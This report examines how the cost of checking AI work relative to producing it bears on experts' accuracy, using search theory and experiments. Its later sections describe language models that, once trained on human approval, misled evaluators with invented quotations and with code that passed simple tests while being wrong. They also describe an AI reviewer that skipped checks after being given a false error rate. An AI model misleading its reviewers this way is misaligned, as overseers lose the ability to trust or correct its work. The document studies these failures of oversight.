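# Verification cost relative to generation cost as a predictor of expert accuracy in judging AI work

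## The claim and the quantities it relates

When an AI system writes a report, a program or a research result, somebody usually has to decide whether the work is good enough to use. This normally takes an expert much less time than doing the work from scratch. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, calls this difference an asymmetry of verification. A sudoku, for example, takes a long time to solve but only moments to check. Much of the thinking about how people can supervise AI systems relies on this asymmetry. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, an interview with Filan, Leike described "evaluation is easier than generation" as the core of many supervision methods. He then co-led OpenAI's team for aligning very capable systems. This report asks how the accuracy of expert judgement changes if the difference narrows.

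*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) describes a thought experiment in which two analysts each ask an AI system for a one-page brief with figures from three companies' filings, a job that would take ninety minutes by hand. One analyst compares the draft with the filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes after thirty-four minutes. The other finds the draft convincing and sends it on after six minutes. Both briefs go out with an expert's approval. The example includes most of the quantities that matter: the time the work would have taken by hand, the time a proper check takes, and the time a reviewer actually spent.

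In its strongest form, the claim is that expert verdicts on AI work are reliable when verifying the work takes much less effort than generating it, and become unreliable as the two amounts of effort converge. A plausible mechanism is the employer's incentive to save time. If a check takes ten minutes and the work takes a day, the expert can check everything, twice if in doubt, and the employer still saves most of the day. If a proper check takes most of a day, little of that saving is left, and the obvious way to keep benefiting from the AI system is to check less thoroughly. A check that takes as much effort as the work also tends to require the expert to redo the analysis. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), which deals with university mathematics, separates bounded checks, which do take less effort than producing the work, from unbounded ones, which demand full competence in the subject. If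 the claim holds, the ratio of verification effort to generation effort could serve as an early warning of unreliable verdicts, because anyone can time a review today, whereas the errors that reviewers miss come to light late or never.

AI safety depends on such verdicts at several points. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people's judgements of an AI system's outputs are the training signal, and Leike worried in the interview with Filan that this method assumes people understand in detail what the system is doing. People also judge whether to release a model, and they approve the work that AI systems do inside the laboratories. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that in August 2026 Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) points out that "leads"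 means Claude completes most of a task while a human supervises, corrects its course and approves the result, and that the definition does not require the human to understand it. The paper calls approval without comprehension meaningless. If expert accuracy fell, people would still rate outputs and approve work, and the paperwork would look the same. The European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) makes a similar point about automated decisions in general, that adding a human to the process does not in itself ensure better outcomes.

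### Verdicts and the truth

*Ground truth* is the correct verdict on a piece of work, obtained by some means more reliable than the review under test. For the brief, the filings supply it, since a figure either matches the printed statement or does not. Most professional work has no comparable source to check against. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study of tasks in 44 occupations, had experts compare deliverables from AI systems with those of human professionals. Experts who judged the same comparison agreed 71% of the time, so one expert's opinion is an unreliable standard for judging another's.

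*Expert accuracy* is the share of an expert's verdicts that match ground truth. A single percentage hides a good deal, because a verdict can go wrong in two directions. A reviewer who passes flawed work commits a false acceptance, and the error that slips through is an *escaped error*. A reviewer who turns down sound work commits a false rejection. Suppose that two reviewers judge the same 1,000 briefs, 50 of which contain a wrong figure. One checks against the filings, imperfectly. The other approves everything. (The numbers are illustrative.)

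| Verdict | Brief is sound (950) | Brief contains a wrong figure (50) |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | Correct acceptance: 890 by the checker, 950 by the approver | False acceptance: 10 by the checker, 50 by the approver |
| Reject | False rejection: 60 by the checker, 0 by the approver | Correct rejection: 40 by the checker, 0 by the approver |

The checker is right 930 times and the approver 950 times. Judged by overall agreement, the approver looks like the better expert, even though the checker caught four in five of the wrong figures and the approver caught none. The distortion grows as AI systems improve. When one brief in a hundred is flawed, approving every brief scores 99%. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) adds that human inspectors miss rare targets disproportionately often, and that the number of items matters as well as the error rate. If a review agency receives three times as many applications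 while better screening halves its error rate, harmful approvals rise by 50%.

False acceptances alone are not an adequate measure either, because a reviewer can eliminate them by rejecting everything. Signal detection theory addresses this by separating sensitivity (how well the reviewer tells flawed work from sound work) from the criterion (how much evidence of a problem the reviewer requires before rejecting). *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) applies the theory to human oversight. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) uses the same separation for language models acting as overseers, to examine whether a longer record of an AI system's working makes errors harder to catch or only makes the overseer more likely to reject work, including sound work. Studies of people can also separate the two by counting acceptances of correct and incorrect AI advice separately, as *Beyond AI advice* (2026) does.

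### Two cost ratios

*Generation cost* is the time or money it takes to produce a piece of work, and a figure for it means little without specifying whether the producer is a human expert or an AI system. *Verification cost* is the expert time, or the price of that time, needed to judge the work to a stated accuracy, and it depends on that accuracy. Wei gives the example of a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to write but which any layperson can quickly see is working. That is true if "working" means that the pages load, but checking whether the site stores passwords safely has a much higher verification cost.

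The *human cost ratio* is the expert time needed to check a piece of work divided by the expert time needed to produce it unaided. In Wei's examples, the ratio is far below 1 for the sudoku and near 1 for adding two 900-digit numbers. It is also near 1 for some data-processing programs, where following somebody else's code takes as long as writing one's own. The ratio can exceed 1 for an essay if every statement is fact-checked, and it is far above 1 for a new diet, which takes a sentence to propose and years to test. People disagree about where long professional tasks fall on this range.

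From the human cost ratio one can work out whether checking beats redoing the work. In GDPval the experts took 404 minutes on average to produce a deliverable, at a cost of $361, and 109 minutes to review one, at $86. That gives a ratio of 0.27 in time and 0.24 in money. Now let an expert try the AI system once, review the draft and, if it fails, do the whole task by hand. Write H for the time the task takes by hand, R for the review, M for the AI system's running time and w for the chance that the draft passes. The expected time is

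M + R + (1 − w)H,

which is less than H exactly when w is greater than (R + M)/H. Since M is only a few minutes here, the human cost ratio is, near enough, the success rate that an AI system must reach before it saves any time at all. For w, Patwardhan and colleagues use the share of drafts that graders preferred to the professional's work. GPT-4o, at 12.5%, falls short of 27%, and using it is slower than working unaided. The model o4-mini, at 29.1%, just clears it.

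The *machine cost ratio* is the time or money needed to check a piece of work divided by the time or money the AI system needs to produce it. GPT-5 took about four and a half minutes and cost 76 cents per deliverable, and checking took 24 times as long and cost 113 times as much. Measured in time, the ratio is the number of full-time reviewers that one AI system would keep busy if it ran without pause, so it is relevant to how much work will need checking. The last two columns below are calculated by dividing the study's averages.

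| Model | Drafts preferred to the professional's | Speed relative to working unaided, one try | Machine cost ratio, time | Machine cost ratio, money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 0.87× | 88 | 1,230 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1.02× | 50 | 301 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 1.08× | 43 | 114 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.12× | 24 | 113 |

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and the study used one average review time for all of them, so it cannot show whether drafts from better models take longer to check. But the machine cost ratio does not always rise as models improve. It fell from GPT-4o to GPT-5 because the newer model worked longer and cost more per task.

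The claim about expert accuracy depends on whether the cost of checking is compared with the cost of production by a human expert or by a machine. On GDPval's tasks, checking costs much less than production by a human expert but 24 times as much as production by GPT-5. Under the human cost ratio, the two costs have not yet converged and may never do so, so the claim can serve as a warning. Under the machine cost ratio, checking has cost more than producing for years, and the claim would imply that experts were already poor judges of AI work when GPT-4o came out. The sudoku example refutes that version, because a computer fills in the grid in a fraction of a second and a person needs perhaps a minute to check it, yet the person's verdict is still sound. The claim is therefore defensible only for the human cost ratio. The machine cost ratio matters in a different way, through the number of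 items among which each reviewer must divide their time.

### From costs to accuracy

Neither ratio affects accuracy directly. *Required review time* is the time a competent expert needs to reach a stated chance of catching an error that is present. *Actual review time* is the time the reviewer spends. The causal hypothesis to test is that task length and output length determine required review time, volume and incentives determine actual review time, and the relation between the two times determines accuracy.

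Confusing the time a reviewer spends with the time an adequate check takes can reverse the warning. Dividing Lijo's logged minutes by ninety gives 0.38 for the analyst who checked (slightly too high, since the thirty-four minutes include corrections) and 0.07 for the one who did not. The lower ratio looks better but belongs to the worthless review. If an organisation computed this ratio from time sheets, it would fall, and so seem to improve, as reviewers began to skim. GDPval's 109 minutes have a milder form of the same weakness, because they are the time paid graders spent on their comparisons, and nobody measured what share of the errors the graders found.

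Required review time grows with the amount of work behind an output. *Task length* is the time a skilled human needs to do a task unaided. Researchers use it to describe AI progress through the *time horizon*, the task length at which an AI system succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50%. Time horizons have been growing fast. If required review time is proportional to Hᵇ, where H is again task length and b is the *checking exponent*, then the human cost ratio varies as Hᵇ⁻¹. If b is 1, the ratio stays constant as tasks get longer. If b is 0.5, a task a hundred times as long needs ten times the review time, but the ratio falls to a tenth. Longer tasks make the two costs converge, as the claim describes, only if b is above 1.

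Output length also adds to required time, since a longer document contains more statements that could be wrong. The *detection curve* gives the chance of finding an error that is present as a function of the time spent checking. A single number, the *mean time to find an error* (κ), can often summarise this curve. It is the average time a reviewer spends checking before finding an error that is present, and it rises as work gets harder to check.

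Actual review time depends on other things, including the length of the queue. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as the 2021–2025 average, and according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human code review has become the bottleneck there. Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of work to overwhelm human oversight long before AI systems produce work that experts cannot understand. If they are right, accuracy could fall while the human cost ratio stays the same.

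Incentives affect the same quantity. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a reviewer who skims a code change as making a cost-benefit decision, and warns that having a human gate does not show how thorough the review was. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models a firm that hands a task to an AI system once the machine's cost falls below the human wage. The firm can afford to verify the result only if verification fits within a budget, which depends on what the task is worth or what the firm will pay for safety. Where automation is cheap and verification is over budget, deploying unchecked work is rational for the firm, though others may bear the harm. The model is theoretical and is not fitted to data, but it shows why comparing the two costs with each other may be a mistake. Each cost has its own threshold, so cheaper generation can make a task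 worth automating without making its verification affordable.

A reviewer's beliefs about the work also affect accuracy. Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer, which allowed tight control but provides no direct evidence about people. The reviewer checked briefs like the one in the opening case, 30% of which contained a planted wrong figure, and Lijo counted how many lines of the filings it looked up. When its instructions gave the true error rate, no brief went out with a wrong figure. When they gave a rate of 3%, the reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Whenever it looked up a line that exposed the error, it corrected the figure. The drafts were the same in both conditions, so the required effort had not changed, and accuracy fell because the reviewer checked less.

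Reviewers can also spend time on checks that don't help. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent, who felt confident while missing silent defects because they ran generic checks instead of producing evidence that would diagnose a fault. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface helped participants find errors faster and raised their confidence but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. Required review time is therefore the time a competent expert would need using a suitable method, and a reviewer's feeling of having checked enough is poor evidence that the actual time has reached it.

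## How the chance of catching an error depends on checking time

Doubling the time spent on a review finds less than twice as many errors, because the reviewer spends part of the added time rechecking material already covered. Search theory gives this relation a standard mathematical form. The theory began in the Second World War, when the US Navy had to find enemy submarines with a limited number of planes and ships (Morse, 1974, *Search Theory*). Bernard Koopman wrote up the results in *Search and Screening* (1946), and Lijo uses one of Koopman's formulas as a detection curve for people who check AI drafts.

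### A search at random

The U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* (1996) derives the formula from three assumptions. First, the object is stationary and equally likely to be anywhere in the search area. Second, the searcher's path is random, meaning that the location of each stretch is independent of the others. Third, the searcher always sees the object if it is within a certain distance of the path, and never sees it if it is farther away.

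If we divide the path into n short pieces, each piece sweeps a fraction C/n of the search area. Here C, the *coverage*, is the total area swept (counting overlaps each time) divided by the size of the search area. One piece misses the object with probability 1 − C/n. Since the pieces are independent, they all miss it with probability (1 − C/n)ⁿ, which approaches exp(−C) for large n. The chance of finding the object is therefore 1 − exp(−C).

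For a reviewer, the area is the draft together with the sources behind it, and the object is an error. If the reviewer covers ground at a steady rate, coverage grows in proportion to the checking time V, and the detection curve is

s(V) = 1 − exp(−V/κ).

The previous section defined κ as the average time a reviewer searching at random takes to find an error that is present. It is also the time the reviewer would need to cover everything once without repetition. The reviewer has a 63% chance of having found the error after κ minutes, 86% after 2κ minutes, and 95% after 3κ minutes. A 90% chance takes 2.3κ minutes and a 99% chance takes 4.6κ. Under random search, the required review time is therefore a multiple of κ that depends only on how reliable the check has to be.

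Morse derives the same curve from a weaker assumption about eyesight. A searcher takes a series of independent glimpses, each with the same small chance g of finding the object. After n glimpses, the chance of having found it is 1 − (1 − g)ⁿ, or roughly 1 − exp(−ng). The searcher may look straight at the object and miss it, but this only makes g smaller and κ longer. In Morse's example, a person looking for one book in a large, unsorted bookcase scans 100 to 200 books a minute. At 150 a minute, a case of 300 books has a κ of two minutes, and one minute of looking finds the book 39% of the time.

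Reviewers don't usually read at random. If a reviewer checks a draft line by line without repeating any, the chance of detection rises in a straight line and reaches 100% when coverage reaches 1. The two curves are furthest apart at that point, where a random search has only a 63% chance of success. The Coast Guard's account quotes Koopman's view that all actual searches lie between these extremes, and *A Search Model for Imperfectly Detected Targets*, a NASA model of people looking for targets on a display, uses the same extremes as bounds on its results. Navigation errors and distractions bring an orderly search closer to the random curve. A reviewer's attention also wanders, so the random search's exponential curve is a reasonable, slightly pessimistic starting point.

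The random curve stops being pessimistic if the whole search pattern is wrong. The Coast Guard's example is a pattern designed for a motionless object but flown over drifting survivors. A reviewer who reads every sentence of a brief for consistency but never opens the filings makes the same kind of mistake. Their chance of catching an error may be far below the random curve even though they feel thorough. *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (2026) treats this gap formally. A searcher can calculate a chance of success from a belief about where the target is, but the real chance depends on the target's true location.

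### How long it pays to check

Lijo, an independent researcher, puts the exponential curve into a model of a reviewer who wants to lose as little time as possible. An AI draft contains an error with probability q. An error that the reviewer finds costs R minutes to repair, and an error that escapes costs c minutes later on, to whoever has to deal with it. If the reviewer checks for V minutes, the expected loss is

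V + qR·s(V) + qc·(1 − s(V)).

The model assumes that a draft has at most one error that matters, that repairs succeed, and that the reviewer knows q. It also assumes that the reviewer chooses V beforehand and spends all of that time checking, even after finding an error.

An extra minute of checking costs one minute. In return, it raises the chance of turning an expensive error into a cheap one, and the value of this is q(c − R) times the rise in s. At the start, s rises by 1/κ per minute, so checking pays at all only if q(c − R)/κ is greater than 1. In other words, the error rate must be above

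q† = κ/(c − R).

Each further minute finds less. The reviewer should stop when the chance that the draft still contains an unfound error, q·exp(−V/κ), has dropped to q†, and this takes

V* = κ ln(q/q†)

minutes. Since the reviewer stops at that point whatever q was to begin with, the rate of escaped errors is q† for every q above the threshold.

A more accurate AI system can save the reviewer time without improving the finished work. With Lijo's values of κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600 minutes, q† is 0.85%. If the system makes an error in 10% of drafts, the reviewer should check each one for about 12 minutes. If it makes errors in only 1%, the reviewer should check each for less than a minute. In both cases, 0.85% of drafts go out with an error. Quality improves only once the system's error rate falls below q†, when the reviewer stops checking.

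Most of this mathematics is old, as Lijo acknowledges. Koopman (1957), in *The Theory of Search*, studied how best to distribute searching effort, and the reviewer's problem is the simplest case. Iida (1984) added a cost for each unit of searching time. Five months before Lijo's paper, *Queue & AI* (2026) also applied the exponential curve to the review of AI drafts, and derived a similar threshold and a checking time that grows with the logarithm of the perceived risk. That model accounts for the delay that each minute of checking causes to other drafts in the queue, so a draft worth checking on a quiet day may not be worth checking on a busy day.

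### When errors get harder to find

Lijo's illustrations vary the AI system's error rate and keep κ fixed. The table instead varies κ to show what happens as checking becomes more time-consuming, with q = 10%, R = 10 and c = 600 minutes. The calculation uses Lijo's formulas but is not in Lijo's paper, and its inputs are assumed rather than measured.

| Mean time to find an error (κ) | Best checking time | Share of errors caught | Flawed drafts passed, per 1,000 drafts | Time needed to catch 90% |
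|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 min | 12 min | 92% | 8 | 12 min |
| 20 min | 22 min | 66% | 34 | 46 min |
| 50 min | 8 min | 15% | 85 | 115 min |
| 59 min | 0 min | 0% | 100 | 136 min |

As errors get harder to find, a rational reviewer checks for longer at first, then for less time, and eventually not at all. The best checking time peaks at about 22 minutes, when κ is also about 22, and reaches zero when κ is 59. The share of errors caught is 1 − κ/59, so it falls steadily as κ rises, even while the best checking time is still increasing.

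Logged review time is therefore hard to interpret without an estimate of κ. A reviewer who spends 12 minutes on each draft could be catching 92% of the errors if κ is 5, or 24% if κ is about 45. A manager could mistake rising review times for growing diligence when the time required is rising faster. The overall share of correct verdicts is also a weak signal, because with no false rejections it falls only from 99% to 90% over the whole table.

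Approving without checking at κ = 59 is the right decision if the costs are right. But c is the full cost of an escaped error, and the reviewer may bear only part of it. If the reviewer counts only 60 of the 600 minutes, q† is already 10% at κ = 5, and the reviewer approves a draft unchecked when it should have been checked for 12 minutes. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) builds its model around this difference between what a worker loses from a mistake and what the institution loses.

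The worker in Huang and colleagues' model can also do the task by hand, which Lijo's reviewer cannot. Huang and colleagues show that very small differences in skill at verification can tip a worker between doing the task by hand, delegating it and checking the result, and delegating it without a check. These jumps occur not only with the exponential curve but with any detection curve that has diminishing returns, provided that each additional unit of checking takes at least as much effort as the last. In the table above, the expected loss at κ = 50 is about 59 minutes per draft, counting the check, the repairs and the escaped errors. An expert who could do the job reliably by hand in 45 minutes would do better to do it by hand. A time-consuming check therefore need not lead to bad verdicts, as long as the expert is free to stop using the AI system and has an incentive to do so.

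### Trusting the AI system too much

The reviewer has so far known the error rate. Suppose instead that the reviewer believes it to be m times lower than it is. On the exponential curve, this reviewer stops checking κ ln m minutes too early and lets through m times as many errors. Once the later cost of those errors is included, Lijo shows that the mistaken belief loses

κ(m − 1 − ln m)

minutes per draft. (The formula holds if q is high enough for even the trusting reviewer to check a little.) In the first row of the table, a reviewer who thinks the error rate is 1% when it is 10% checks for 50 seconds instead of 12 minutes and catches 15% of the errors instead of 92%. The clock shows a saving of about 12 minutes per draft, but the total loss is 33 minutes. Too little trust is much cheaper. Believing the error rate to be ten times higher than it is costs 7 minutes per draft.

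The size of over-trust's effects depends on the curve being exponential, but their direction is the same for any curve. Someone who thinks errors are rarer than they are expects each minute of checking to catch fewer of them, so over-trust never lengthens a review or improves the finished work.

Over-trust also becomes more dangerous as κ rises, because a smaller underestimate of the error rate is enough to make a reviewer skip the check completely. Lijo does not discuss this, but it follows from the threshold. The reviewer in the table would have to underestimate the error rate by a factor of about 12 to skip the check at κ = 5, but only by a factor of 3 at κ = 20 and 1.2 at κ = 50.

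A reviewer could estimate the error rate accurately by auditing drafts, but would need many of them. If k audited drafts are all clean, the reviewer can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 3/k. Showing that it is below Lijo's threshold of 0.85% would take full checks of 352 drafts of the same kind, all of them clean.

### A test on AI reviewers

Lijo tested parts of the model in an experiment with no human subjects. The reviewer, an AI system called Claude Sonnet 5.5, checked drafts of briefs that gave revenue, net income and operating margin for three companies, based on quarterly reports to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The companies had filed these reports after the models' training data was collected. Some drafts contained one planted error, such as a figure from an earlier period or a figure with two digits swapped. The reviewer could look up one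 line of a filing at a time, and it needed nine lookups to check a whole brief. It was instructed to count each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as a loss of 10 hours, so a full check took 27 minutes and was worthwhile at error rates above 4.5%. A program then compared every final brief with the filings. The study took 540 sessions in total.

One part of the experiment measured the detection curve directly by fixing the number of lookups and giving the reviewer 25 flawed drafts at each level. The reviewer caught none of the errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three, and 100% with nine. An exponential curve with a κ of 3.1 lookups fitted these results slightly better than a straight line did, but the fit is loose, since the curve gives 28%, 62% and 95% for one, three and nine lookups. The reviewer aimed its first lookup better than chance, and each further lookup added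 eight or nine percentage points. This steady gain is closer to what we would expect from working through a list, which can be finished, than from a random search, which can always miss something.

In another part, Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate and let it decide how much to check. Average effort rose with the logarithm of the error rate, as the model predicts, but in 96% of the 120 reviews the reviewer made either no lookups or all nine. At an error rate of 2%, three in four reviews had no lookups. Reviews covered every line 54% of the time at an error rate of 5%, and every time at 10% or higher.

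When the detection curve is straight, every lookup is equally valuable, so the best policy is to do all of them or none. The measured curve was nearly straight after the first lookup, and Lijo estimated that the reviewer lost at most about four minutes per draft by ignoring partial checks. If a full checklist takes T minutes, then with the figures in the table above, the best policy catches every error until T reaches 59 minutes and none beyond that. Accuracy would then drop suddenly instead of declining steadily as in the table, and no one could predict the drop from a record of past accuracy.

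In the over-trust test from the previous section, the instructions gave the error rate as 3% when it was 30%. The false figure led the reviewer to make 7.2 fewer lookups per draft, out of nine. By the time values set in the prompt, this saved about 21 minutes of checking per draft but added 135 minutes of losses from escaped errors. Lijo also tested an instruction to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified. In 26 of 40 reviews, the AI reviewer called the 3% figure unverified but still looked nothing up.

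These results come from one AI model whose prompt stated the costs, so they partly reflect a system following instructions. Lijo fixed the hypotheses before the main run but did not register them externally, and prepared the paper with substantial help from Claude, which is in the same model family as the reviewer. The errors were also artificial. When Lijo had another model, Claude Haiku 5.5, write the briefs, it made no mistakes in 140 of them. Experiments that put people under time limits are better evidence about human reviewers.

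### Other curves, and errors that nobody would find

The exponential curve assumes that the tenth minute of checking is as likely to expose a still-hidden error as the first. Forrest (1975), in *Some Notes on Search, Detection and Localization Modeling*, gives a general form in which the rate of detection γ can change over time:

s(V) = 1 − exp(−∫γ(t)dt), with the integral running from 0 to V.

A constant rate γ of 1/κ gives the exponential curve. The rate will fall if reviewers tire or find the easy errors first. It will rise if they have to understand the work before they can see its errors. A short check is then worth almost nothing, so the choice is again between a long check and none. De Guenin (1961), in *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, called the exponential assumption fairly realistic for many military uses but a poor fit for others, and extended Koopman's theory beyond it. Lijo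 tried one curve with a falling rate and one with a rising rate. With both, checking time no longer followed the logarithm of the error rate, and the rate of escaped errors was no longer constant. Over-trust still made the work faster and worse in 11 of 12 comparisons and changed nothing in the other.

Errors also differ in how hard they are to find. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a benchmark of planted errors in papers on astrophysics and machine learning. Most of the AI reviewers it covers caught more of the blatant errors than of the subtle ones, and even the strongest missed many of the subtle ones. If half of all errors have a κ of 2 minutes and the other half a κ of 50 minutes, a reviewer will have found 59% of them after ten minutes. A single exponential curve fitted to that result would overstate how complete the review is after twenty minutes, predicting 83% instead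 of the true 66%, because almost all the errors left after the first ten minutes are hard ones.

The chance of missing an error could fall even more slowly with checking time. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical paper on scientific discovery by AI systems, assumes that an automated checker's false acceptances fall as a power of the effort spent. If they fall in inverse proportion, each tenfold reduction takes ten times the effort, whereas on the exponential curve each one takes another 2.3κ minutes. Meeting a high standard of review would then take far more effort than Lijo's model implies. κ may also vary for the same piece of work. *Search times and probability of detection in time-limited search* (2005), which draws on US Army modelling, reports that the mean time to detect a target is shorter when the search has a time limit. A κ measured without a deadline may therefore be too high for reviewers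 who have one.

Lijo's model allows one error per draft. Allowing more makes it easier to detect that a draft has errors but harder to find them all, and both jobs are often called review. Suppose a draft contains three errors, each with a κ of 5 minutes, and the reviewer checks for 12 minutes. If the reviewer only has to accept or reject the draft, finding any one error is enough, and the chance of doing so is above 99.9%. If the reviewer has to send out a clean draft, they must find all three, and the chance drops to about 75%. With ten errors, the chance of finding them all is about 39%. These figures assume that the reviewer keeps looking after finding an error. Radiologists use the term *satisfaction of search* for the tendency to miss a second abnormality after finding a first, and a reviewer who stops after correcting one mistake will pass on the rest.

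Stopping early does less harm if a draft has at most one error, because once the reviewer finds it there is nothing left to find. In Lijo's analysis of this case, the reviewer stops on finding the error or when the chance that the draft still contains one has fallen to q†. Among drafts accepted without the reviewer finding an error, the error rate is then exactly q†. Over all drafts the rate is a little lower, and slightly more errors escape with a better AI system. With the values used earlier, 0.84% of drafts go out with an error if the system's error rate is 2%, compared with 0.60% if it is 30%.

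The model also leaves out false alarms. Forrest notes that search theory often ignores them, on the assumption that they take little of the searcher's time. Morse allows for them by lowering the search rate. The figure of 100 to 200 books a minute already includes the time the person at the bookcase loses by sometimes pulling out the wrong book. The same adjustment works for reviewers. If a reviewer with a κ of 20 minutes meets a false alarm after every 20 minutes of reading and needs 10 minutes to clear it, κ is effectively 30 minutes, and the share of errors caught in the example above falls from 66% to 49%.

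When an AI tool flags possible errors, ruling out false alarms can be a large part of the reviewer's work. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), human researchers examined 316 possible mistakes that an AI checker had flagged in published AI papers and confirmed 263, so about one flag in six was wrong. The same checker found 60% of 90 planted mistakes. Reviewers also sometimes mistake a false alarm for a real error. Each extra minute spent checking sound work is another chance to reject it by mistake, so if nearly all the work is sound, longer checks can lower the overall share of correct verdicts even as they catch more errors.

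A more serious departure from the model comes from errors that a reviewer would never find, because they lie outside the reviewer's knowledge or leave no trace in the available material. The exponential curve climbs towards 100%. If only a fraction a of errors is findable, the curve becomes

s(V) = a(1 − exp(−V/κ))

and levels off at a. *Queue & AI* allows for an irreducible error of this kind. Working through Lijo's optimisation again with the new curve gives an escaped-error rate of (1 − a)q + q†, so better AI systems do now improve the finished work, because they make fewer of the errors that no reviewer can see. With a = 80%, q = 10% and κ = 5 minutes, the reviewer should check for 11 minutes, and catches 72% of errors instead of 92%. At κ = 20 the share is 46% instead of 66%, and the reviewer gives up when κ reaches 47 minutes instead of 59.

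If the chance of catching an error has a ceiling of 80%, no amount of checking time will raise it to 90%. Slowing down helps very little, but a different kind of check can raise the ceiling. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates this for SNAP, the US food-assistance programme, with an AI system that flags payment errors of the types it can detect and staff who correct them. When the AI flagged 60% of the detectable errors, 17 jurisdictions met their target, and when it flagged all of them, 21 did. Adding ordinary human review of the unflagged cases brought the number to 25 even at the 60% rate, because staff could find types of error that the AI could not detect.

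## Review time per item: what experiments found

An experiment on review time needs work with a known ground truth and control over how long people spend judging it. The experimenter can then vary the work within a fixed time, or vary the time across comparable work. The best-known experiment on AI outputs fixed the time. Most of the evidence on varying the time comes from radiology, where researchers were already testing readers under time limits in the 1980s.

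### Fixed time, harder outputs

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked people to judge the outputs of two small language models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewarded the models for winning approval. One group of 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students hired through a freelancing site, worked on reading comprehension. Each evaluator saw a long passage, a question about it, two possible answers, and the model's choice with an argument for it, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. A second group, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering with Python experience, had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it and write their own tests.

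The ground truth for the reading questions came from three to five people who answered them without a time limit. For the programs, it came from tests, an average of 34 per problem. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts, never saw the same question twice, and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after training.

Collecting a human verdict at every step of training would have cost too much, so Wen and colleagues used automatic substitutes for human approval. For reading, they trained the model in two separate runs, one rewarded by a predictor of human judgements on similar arguments and the other by a predictor of users' general preferences between chatbots. For programming, they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average.

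| Task and source of the reward | Time limit | Wrong verdicts, before and after training | False acceptances, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 3 min | 42.9%, then 58.5% | 41.0%, then 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 3 min | 40.8%, then 48.2% | 46.7%, then 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 10 min | 31.3%, then 45.7% | 29.6%, then 47.9% |

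False acceptances are the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, counting only questions the model got wrong both before and after training. Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the models hardly improved at the tasks. In the first row, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

Evaluators put in about as much effort after the model was trained as before, so less effort does not explain their drop in accuracy. The reading evaluators used their full three minutes in both conditions. The programming evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The drop was also widespread, with between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the condition, making more mistakes on the trained model's output. Since accuracy fell while review time stayed almost the same, the time needed for an accurate review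 must have risen.

The exponential detection curve gives a rough estimate of how much time evaluators would have needed. If they accepted every program in which they found no error, a false acceptance rate of 29.6% after nine minutes corresponds to a κ of 7.4 minutes, and a rate of 47.9% after slightly more than nine minutes corresponds to a κ of 12.6 minutes. To catch 90% of the wrong programs, an evaluator would have needed about 17 minutes per program before the training and 29 minutes after it, roughly two and three times as long as they had.

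This estimate assumes that evaluators would have found the remaining errors by carrying on in the same way, which is doubtful. Wrong programs from the untrained model typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, while those from the trained model could pass all three to five of an evaluator's tests. One program passed four of an evaluator's tests but only 27% of the benchmark's tests. The trained model also wrote more tangled code with fewer helper functions, so evaluators could no longer spot the fault by reading and had to rely on testing. A sixth simple test would have helped little, because they needed harder tests or enough time to untangle the code. An experiment with a single time limit can't distinguish errors that take longer to find from errors that the reviewer's method will never find.

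In the reading task, three minutes was too short to read a whole passage. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), or roughly 3,750 words, which take 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. Evaluators had to rely on the model's argument to find the relevant part of the text, and the trained model was better at supporting wrong answers with selected or invented quotations. Their verdicts probably depended as much on the quality of the argument as on the passage.

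The evaluators also rejected many correct programs. Before training, the error rate was higher for all programs than for wrong programs alone, so evaluators must have rejected correct programs at least as often as they accepted wrong ones, roughly a third of the time. This is approximate because Wen and colleagues calculated the two rates on different sets of questions. Ten minutes was too short for a reliable verdict even on the easier outputs.

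### Was training on approval the cause?

Wen and colleagues also trained the models on the ground truth, rewarding an answer only if it was correct and a program only if it passed every test. On a random subset of 160 questions, correctness improved and false acceptances rose much less than they had with the approval reward. On programming, evaluators became more confident and their confidence matched their accuracy better. The approval reward, rather than training in general, therefore made the work so much harder to judge.

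But the approval training had serious flaws. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and found that the reading model was given only the beginning of each passage during training. In 86% to 88% of cases, the shortened text did not contain enough information to answer the question. The program that supplied the reward was given none of the passage, so it had no way to favour correct answers. When they repeated the original training, the resulting models answered with the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

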